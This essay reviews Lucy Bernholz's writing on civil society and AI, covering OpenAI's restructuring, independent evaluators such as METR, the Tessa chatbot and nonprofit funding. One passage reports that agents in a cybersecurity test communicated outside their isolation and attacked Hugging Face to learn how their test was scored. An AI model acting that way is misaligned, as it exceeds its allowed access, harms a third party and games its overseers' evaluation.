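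The coalition had no power to block the plan. In American law, state attorneys general have the main responsibility for protecting charitable assets. Delaware's attorney general had authority over OpenAI because it was incorporated there, and California's because it operated there. So the coalition petitioned officials and campaigned in public. Elon Musk had separately sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit commitment, and The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* describes a brief that Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed for former employees, urging the court to take the original nonprofit form seriously.

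In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general approved a revised plan that October. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' profits, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. In *OpenAI*, a podcast episode with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, Wiblin (2025) describes what the attorneys general obtained. The nonprofit's mission legally overrides profit on questions of safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of an unsafe model, and the nonprofit holds 26% of the company.

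That 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which puts the whole company at about $500 billion. It made the foundation one of the richest charities in the world. But the foundation gave up something valuable in return, because the new structure removed the limits on what investors could earn. The foundation's control comes from its right to appoint and remove the company's directors, not from its stake.

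The 2026 dispute over the foundation's independence is mainly about whether it would ever use its right to halt a model against the company. At the time of the restructuring, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports worries about this shared leadership and about the foundation's financial dependence on the company. A director who voted to halt a model would be acting against a company they also helped to run, and would be reducing the value of the foundation's endowment.

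Later appointments were mixed. The OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run large financial companies, had joined "OpenAI's boards", and that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, had joined the foundation's board. In March 2026 the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, explained in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* how it would start to use its new resources. The foundation pledged $1 billion in grants the same day, Beaty (2026) reported in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*.

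Bernholz wrote in 2020 that nonprofits become reluctant to oppose companies whose gifts they accept. The OpenAI Foundation's grants raise this difficulty. According to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations in December 2025, an average of about $195,000 each. To the foundation's credit, the organisations can spend the money as they like. But a small group that hopes for a second grant has reason to be careful about criticising OpenAI, even if nobody asks it to be.

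The case shows that civil society has some power over AI companies, but that this power depends heavily on public officials. More than 60 organisations helped draw attention to a transaction that OpenAI might otherwise have settled with its investors, and the nonprofit kept legal control it had been about to lose. It is impossible to say how much of this the coalition achieved, since the lawsuit, the former employees and the attorneys general's own inquiries all pushed OpenAI in the same direction. OpenAI could have ignored the coalition if two officials had not had the power to refuse the transaction. The coalition wanted the foundation to be independent but did not get this, and none of its members got a seat on the foundation.

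### Watchdogs from the circles she distrusts

Events have given less support to Bernholz's view of people who worry about catastrophe. Wiblin's podcast belongs to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, and his guest had campaigned against OpenAI's original plan. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded and Open Philanthropy helped to fund. In Blueprint 2024, Bernholz had asked civil society to oversee AI companies and demand transparency from them, and by 2026 METR was doing much of this.

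In July 2026, during a test of their cybersecurity skills, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

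The agents attacked a real company without OpenAI telling them to, so nobody can now describe loss of control over AI as purely a future concern, as Bernholz could in 2023. The incident does not show that AI will destroy humanity. But it weakens her contrast between real harms now and speculative harms later, because the people who had worried about the speculative harms were well prepared to investigate it.

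METR was just as willing to contradict Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Findings like these would be unlikely if the people who warn about catastrophic risk were only serving the industry.

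The terms of METR's access partly answer Bernholz. Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In the November assessment, it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. OpenAI lets METR and three other assessors publish independently, but it can redact confidential information and ask for delays (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026).

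Anthropic may have a good reason for the redactions, but readers cannot judge it without the evidence. The comparison with banks is also incomplete, because the law entitles a bank examiner to see the books, whereas METR has its access because Anthropic agreed to give it. Bernholz's argument about dependence applies here too, since an outside evaluator relies on the company for the means to check it. METR has still published unwelcome findings, so this dependence weakens the check but does not remove it.

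No reply from Bernholz to any of this is easy to find, and both Blueprints predate it. She could fairly say that a few technical experts inside two companies are still a small group, and that none of them represents tenants or call-centre workers. She could also point to her July 2023 advice to build systems that cause no harm now, "for they will also cause less harm later". The break-in fits that advice well. But she would have to give up the suggestion that concern about catastrophe mainly protects the industry.

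### No single group

In Blueprint 2024, Bernholz imagines donors asking whether the world needs 167 organisations devoted to safe AI. She responds by asking whether "any one group" should dominate decisions about which human values developers encode. She clearly thinks not, and calls the field's size and fragmentation "a feature, not a bug".

In a June 2024 essay for Alliance magazine, which she reprinted in Blueprint 2025, Bernholz argues that how people govern something makes it a common good. She says a critical test is whether its users control it and make decisions about it. Her main example is the fediverse, a network of separately run social media servers that can exchange posts. Anyone with the skill and money can add a server and set its rules, and people who dislike those rules can go elsewhere.

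Control by users works better for social media than it would for most AI. When a city's fraud model turns down a tenant for a benefit, the model's user is the city, and the tenant would be no better off if city officials controlled the model completely. She also cannot leave, as a social media user can move to another server, because only one city runs the benefit. For advanced models, very few groups could afford to leave and train their own. Bernholz needs a different principle, one that gives a say to the people a system affects. She seems to want one, since elsewhere she calls for "democratic participation" and asks what those people can do when a decision goes against them.

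Bernholz leaves open how to choose who speaks for the people affected, a role that unions, churches and digital-rights groups could all claim. She also leaves open whether representatives with seats on a board or a regulator would have votes or only the right to comment, and whether the law would oblige a company to stop if they voted against it. The principle that no single group should dominate does not settle these questions, because a company could remain in charge if many groups took part but none had a vote.

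Recent attempts to include civil society in AI governance show that the terms of participation matter. Before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, more than 100 organisations and experts complained in an open letter that the closed-door event left out the communities and workers most affected by AI. The EU did better with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, prepared in 2024 and 2025, by letting nearly 1,000 participants comment on drafts. But AI companies also had separate workshops with the people drafting the code of practice, and campaigners objected that this gave the companies privileged access.

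Where governments have offered the public less say in AI, groups have organised their own processes. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Governance of AI* lists a People's AI Action Plan, which more than 130 organisations launched to oppose President Trump's AI orders, and a People's Panel for AI in Manchester, which trains residents to influence AI projects. Both let people say what they want, but companies and governments don't have to act on it.

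Legal powers may help civil society groups more than a seat where decisions are made. The Eyes on OpenAI coalition had no vote on the company's restructuring, but it had influence because two attorneys general could refuse the plan. If organisations representing affected people could go to court themselves, or compel a company to hand over its test results, they would depend less on finding a sympathetic official. Bernholz does not propose either power in the Blueprints, though both would serve her aim of an independent check better than more consultation.

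## What she asks nonprofits and foundations to do

Most of Bernholz's readers work for nonprofits or foundations, and by late 2023 vendors and consultants were telling them that they needed an "AI strategy". In Blueprint 2024, Bernholz tells them to look first at how others use AI on the people their organizations serve. Her remaining advice, spread over the last two Blueprints, is to refuse or limit AI products, pressure the companies that make them, and build alternatives.

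### Cameras and door codes

Bernholz offers nine questions for any field a nonprofit works in, and gives cameras and door codes in housing as an example. A dispute in Brooklyn that predates the questions shows how they would apply. In 2018 the owner of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a complex of about 700 rent-stabilised flats, planned to install face recognition at the entrances.

Bernholz first asks whether the public sector uses AI in the field. Here a private landlord planned to use it, but Bernholz's second question, whether the people affected know about a system and understand it, also applies. The tenants learned of the plan before it went ahead because the landlord needed the state housing agency's permission. To judge the plan, they also had to know who would own the scans of their faces, how long the owner would keep them, and whether the police could ask for them.

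She also asks whether people can opt out. A tenant with a regulated rent cannot easily move to avoid a landlord's cameras the way a shopper can go to another shop, so the tenant's consent means little unless the landlord also offers a key. Recourse means that somebody will answer at midnight when the entry system fails to recognise a resident.

Her question about results across a whole population is the hardest for one tenant to answer, because each tenant sees only their own problems at the door. In December 2019 the US standards agency NIST reported that many face recognition algorithms made far more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. Most of the tenants at Atlantic Plaza were Black, and a false match at an entrance lets in the wrong person.

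Her worry that cameras may keep residents from meeting applied here too. When some tenants handed out leaflets about the plan in the lobby, management sent them a warning with pictures from its existing cameras.

More than 130 tenants filed objections with the state agency with help from legal-aid lawyers, and the landlord dropped the plan in November 2019. The tenants could use what they had learned because the agency had the power to refuse the landlord. Bernholz doesn't explain in her list how a charity could make a landlord answer. The list is also one-sided, because she designed all nine questions to protect people from AI that others use on them. A charity that asked only these questions could overlook tools that tenants want, such as a chatbot that helps them write an appeal.

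### Refusal and the Luddites

Blueprint 2024 urges civil society to "redirect, reshape, and refuse the AI hype". Bernholz's model is the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Drawing on Brian Merchant's book *Blood in the Machine*, she argues that they were skilled workers who had often adopted new tools, and that people wrongly remember them as haters of technology. They objected to factory owners using machines to replace them with cheaper labour, including children, and keeping the gains.

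This account of the Luddites' motives is fair, but they lost. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, soldiers put the movement down, and the factories spread. The law also barred workers from forming unions to bargain over the machines. Hollywood's striking writers, whom Bernholz compares to the Luddites, had the right to unionize and achieved much more.

Her other argument for refusal is that regulators will find it easier to control AI "if everyone isn't already hooked on it". Once a charity has moved its casework onto a product, a rule that restricts the product also disrupts the casework, so the charity has a reason to oppose the rule. David Collingridge described a wider version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear,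 society can't easily change the technology because too many people depend on it. Bernholz uses the half of this dilemma that favours early action but says little about the risk that early rules may address the wrong harms.

Nonprofits were also too small a part of the market to keep businesses and consumers from depending on AI. But by refusing to depend on it themselves, they could protect their freedom to campaign against the companies that sold it.

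In Blueprint 2024, Bernholz tells readers, "You will use AI at work. You don't have a choice." Companies had already built AI into office software and video calls. She does not recommend refusing AI completely, but advises nonprofits to limit the data they enter, train their boards, buy insurance and perhaps run small experiments in isolation. They can also change their websites to tell AI companies' crawlers not to copy their pages, although a crawler can ignore the request.

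By October 2025 she had become stricter. Weiss (2025), in *AI Deserves CEO-Level Attention, Now*, reports that she was advising foundations and nonprofits to avoid AI platforms altogether and had told him, "Agentic AI is not your friend." Almost everyone else he interviewed thought the sector had to engage with AI. She had been more relaxed about using AI herself. She tried analysing the old Blueprints with Google's NotebookLM, but learned very little and cut the results from Blueprint 2025. The same edition still invites readers to ask her NotebookLM for past buzzwords.

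### The chatbot that changed

Bernholz's main cautionary example is Tessa, a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA). In her telling, NEDA launched an AI-powered chatbot in 2022 to cut costs and "possibly stave off a unionizing effort", then took it down after users reported that it gave dangerous advice. Reporters confirmed the dangerous advice, but the rest of the story is more complicated than her account suggests.

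NEDA's helpline had five or six paid staff and about 200 volunteers, who dealt with nearly 70,000 people in a year. On 31 March 2023, days after the staff announced a union, NEDA told them they would be laid off, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. NEDA denied that the union was the reason, and Fortune (2023) reported that its officials cited waiting times and legal liability. A spokesperson told Vice that the chatbot Tessa was not a replacement for the helpline, which is hard to reconcile with the board chair's reference to "a transition to Tessa" on a call with staff. The timing makes Bernholz's suspicion about the union reasonable but does not prove it.

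The version of Tessa that researchers tested on 700 women could give only prewritten replies. It did not use generative AI because its designers thought AI was not ready for people with eating disorders. The chatbot that NEDA withdrew around the end of May 2023 had recommended losing weight, counting calories and measuring body fat, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023). NEDA had at first dismissed a complaint about this advice.

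Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added a generative question-and-answer feature in a 2022 upgrade. Cass and NEDA disagreed about whether their arrangement allowed this, and only the contract could settle the question. Cass's founder told NPR that NEDA's contract covered the change (Michigan Public, 2023). NEDA's chief executive said that Cass had made it without NEDA's awareness or approval (WYSU, 2023), and NEDA said in a statement to Cheddar that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming".

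Tessa is weaker evidence for refusing all chatbots than Bernholz suggests, but better evidence for her argument about digital dependence. If NEDA's account is true, a charity chose a cautious tool that researchers had tested, and its vendor replaced it with something else. Better models would not prevent a vendor from doing that, and they have not reliably fixed the bad advice either. *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) found that language models still readily go along with unsafe requests about eating disorders.

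### Does a nonprofit need an AI strategy?

In December 2023 Bernholz wrote that most organisations needed no AI strategy beyond "Know what you're giving away". Her reasons were that nonprofits had too little data, the models were "BS spewers", and any efficiency gain would not be worth the long-term costs.

The first reason was already weak when she wrote it. A charity needs plenty of data to train a model that predicts which families will lose their homes, but hardly any to have a language model draft a grant report, because a company has already trained that model.

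Her second reason for doing without AI, that chatbots are "BS spewers", is no longer a good one. The phrase was a harsh but recognisable description of the chatbots of 2023. The best models still make mistakes, but by late 2026 they could work as agents and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A small charity that could never afford a programmer can now use them to build a working database.

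Most nonprofits had gained only a little from AI by the end of 2025. That December, Virtuous' *2026 Nonprofit AI Adoption Report* (2026) surveyed 346 organisations about their fundraising and found that 92% used AI. Nearly four in five reported small to moderate improvements, and 7% reported a major strategic effect, according to NonProfit PRO's *Nonprofit AI Adoption Hits 92%, But Only 7% See Major Impact*. Google's *Putting AI to Work for Your Mission*, a survey of 6,461 nonprofits, reports a larger benefit, with staff who used AI saving an average of 8.8 hours a week. Both companies sell software to nonprofits and have a reason to report large benefits, so Virtuous' modest findings are more persuasive.

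The gains may be small because AI has little to offer nonprofits outside technical fields such as medicine and climate research, as Hauser thinks in *Don't Presuppose AI Has an Inevitably Positive Purpose* (2026). Or nonprofits may have barely tried to use it. In the Virtuous survey, 65% described their use as reactive and individual. In Bridgespan's *Turning AI Opportunity into Strategy* (2026), 70% of nonprofit leaders and staff believed their organisations were missing meaningful uses of AI, and only 8% reported having a plan for adopting it over the next year or two.

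The second explanation fits better with what the models can now do, though believing that opportunities are being missed doesn't show that they exist. The aid organisation Mercy Corps provides better evidence. Weiss reports that when war broke out in Sudan in 2023, it obtained ten years of satellite images of the country's crops and used AI to compare them with current ones. Its team could then see where people were most vulnerable. Bernholz had allowed for cases like this. Blueprint 2024 says that large, well-resourced nonprofits may find uses for AI.

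Her third reason applies even when the models work well, and it gets stronger as they improve. A chatbot needs only a few facts to draft a letter, but an agent that manages a charity's appointments needs its calendar, its inbox and probably its client list. The vendor therefore gets more of the charity's data as the product becomes more useful. Few nonprofits have prepared for this. Hilborn Charity eNews' *AI Equity Project 2025* (2025) reports that three in four used AI and only 15% had any safeguards.

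Nonprofits can reduce the privacy risk without giving up AI. Weiss's interviewees recommend removing names before using a system like ChatGPT, or keeping personal data in a "closed" system such as Snowflake, a cloud data service. One described her organisation's space there as a secure "tenant", a word Bernholz uses to criticise cloud software. A closed system still leaves the data on a company's servers, but it is much safer than pasting a client list into a public chatbot.

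A nonprofit therefore needs an AI strategy in 2026, at least to decide which records to keep out of all AI systems. Bernholz's advice to know what you are giving away was a good starting point for one.

### Lawsuits, strikes and ratings

When Bernholz wrote Blueprint 2024, she thought lawsuits and strikes were setting standards for AI in the United States faster than legislation. A year later, she told readers to watch the copyright suits that the comedian Sarah Silverman and The New York Times had brought over training data.

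Silverman and other authors sued Meta and OpenAI. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown that the company's AI training harmed the market for their books. His ruling covered only the thirteen authors in the case, and he wrote that training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Another judge let the Times's main claims against OpenAI and Microsoft proceed. Neither that suit nor Silverman's against OpenAI had reached trial by the end of 2025.

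The largest payout came in a different case. A judge ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic could lawfully train on books but could not keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

Authors, publishers and AI companies all gained from that settlement. The companies could now cite a ruling that training on books they had bought was legal. Nonprofits gained very little. Copyright protects whoever owns a piece of writing, but Bernholz is mostly concerned about people whom a system monitors or evaluates. In American law nobody can own a fact, so copyright barely protects a list of migrants' names and addresses. Privacy law would protect it better.

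The 2023 strikes achieved more for the people who took part. After nearly five months on strike, Hollywood's writers won a contract under which studios cannot require them to use AI and must tell them when material they receive is AI-generated. They did not win a ban on training AI with their scripts. Actors won rules on consent and payment for digital replicas. Bernholz also counts the car workers' strike, but that was mainly about pay and the move to electric vehicles. Writers and actors succeeded because the studios needed their work, whereas people applying for a benefit have nothing comparable to withhold.

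Groups without copyrights or workers can still publish ratings of AI products. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit whose AI ratings Bernholz links to, spent four months testing ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with a Stanford lab. Klein (2025) reported in *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* that in November 2025 they warned teenagers not to use chatbots for mental health advice or emotional support. Common Sense Media criticised ChatGPT even though it had announced a partnership with OpenAI in January 2024.

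Companies do not have to act on ratings, however. Bernholz recalls that social media platforms largely gave up fighting election misinformation even after nonprofits gave them "scathing report cards". Ratings probably work best when a parent, school or regulator can use them to refuse a product.

### What makes a common good

Bernholz's last proposal is to build things that companies do not control. In her June 2024 essay on common goods, she classifies a resource by how people govern it, "not what it is". The same field can be a shared pasture or a private estate, depending on who decides which animals may graze there. She applies this to digital resources, so an archive of photographs could belong to a company or be a common good run by its users.

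Bernholz's claim is about how a resource is owned and run, whereas economists usually start from the nature of the resource. They call a fishery a "common-pool resource" because it is hard to keep people out and each catch leaves fewer fish. Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel Prize for her work on such resources, showed that the people who use them often manage them well under rules they make themselves. She also distinguished the resource from the arrangements for owning and running it. Bernholz's focus on those arrangements is useful for digital goods, because copying a file does not use it up, so restricted access is a greater danger than overuse.

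Her main example, the fediverse, shows both the strength and the limit of her definition. In 2019 Gab, a social network popular with the far right, moved to fediverse software. Many servers blocked it, which users of a company's platform could not have done for themselves, but nobody could expel Gab from the network. Shared governance let each community control its own space but did not make the whole network good. Bernholz accepts this, writing that managing things in common is necessary for pursuing the common good but is not the same thing.

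Signal doesn't meet her definition, because a nonprofit foundation runs it and its users do not vote on its decisions. She still praises it in Blueprint 2025 for protecting people's rights and for its nonprofit structure, which brings restrictions on money and some accountability. Signal also rents servers from big cloud companies, including Amazon. Encryption stops Amazon from reading the messages, but Signal still went down in October 2025 when Amazon's cloud service failed.

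Data trusts might be closer to what the Brooklyn tenants needed. A trust could hold a building's entry records under rules the tenants had agreed to, and refuse to tell a landlord who had attended a meeting. It would need money, technical staff and a legal duty to the tenants. Without that duty, a company could set up a "trust" mainly to make its own data collection look respectable.

Much of this overlaps with public-interest technology, a field named by analogy with public-interest law. The Ford Foundation became interested after it struggled in 2013 to find technologists who could work with the groups it funded. Bridgespan's *Public Interest Technology in the Age of AI* (2026) describes more than a decade of investment by Ford, the Siegel Family Endowment and others. Bernholz's own terms are closer to "digital public infrastructure", the title of her essay in *Blueprint 2023* (Bernholz,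 2023). Public-interest technology is largely about expertise, such as an engineer's help for a tenants' group. Her essay on common goods is about control, which tenants can still lack over a system built by a well-meaning engineer.

A charity that cannot afford to train its own model can run a small one with downloadable weights on its own computer. This keeps its files from going to a vendor, but the model's behavior still depends on the company that trained it.

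### Who pays

Ten foundations outside effective altruism pledged $200 million for AI governance in late 2023. Bernholz cautiously welcomed the money and said it would be important to watch which organisations and communities received it. In 2025, ten foundations committed $500 million to a coalition called Humanity AI, which the Center for Effective Philanthropy says aims to keep human needs, equity and civil society at the centre of AI's development. Ford and MacArthur belong to both groups. The OpenAI Foundation pledged twice Humanity AI's total in a single announcement in March 2026, so a group that wants to criticise OpenAI has a smaller pool of independent money to draw on.

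Only 11% of funders gave nonprofits any support for using AI, according to the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *As AI Use Proliferates in the Social Sector* (2025), and fewer than 20% of nonprofit leaders said their funders had raised the subject. Bernholz's programme also needs foundation money, though she would not want it spent on more chatbots. A housing charity with three employees cannot question landlords, read vendors' contracts and protect its files without more staff.

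Relying on foundations creates a problem for Bernholz's argument. Like the effective altruist donors she criticises, the people who run Ford and MacArthur are a small group with its own worldview, and voters cannot remove them. Bernholz partly agrees with this objection. She calls donor-advised funds and philanthropic companies "opaque and unaccountable", and in Blueprint 2025 she hopes for less money in permanent institutions with weak accountability.

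Rob Reich, who edited *Philanthropy in Democratic Societies* with Bernholz and Chiara Cordelli, has defended foundations because they don't answer to voters or customers and so can pay for long, risky experiments. This is a good argument for funding Signal or an untried data trust, which people can choose not to use, but a weaker one for paying the people who write AI rules, since everyone has to follow the law. Bernholz should judge such grants by the same standard whether they come from Ford or from effective altruists. Foundations could partly meet that standard by publishing every grant and giving tenants, workers and other affected people a vote on who receives the money.
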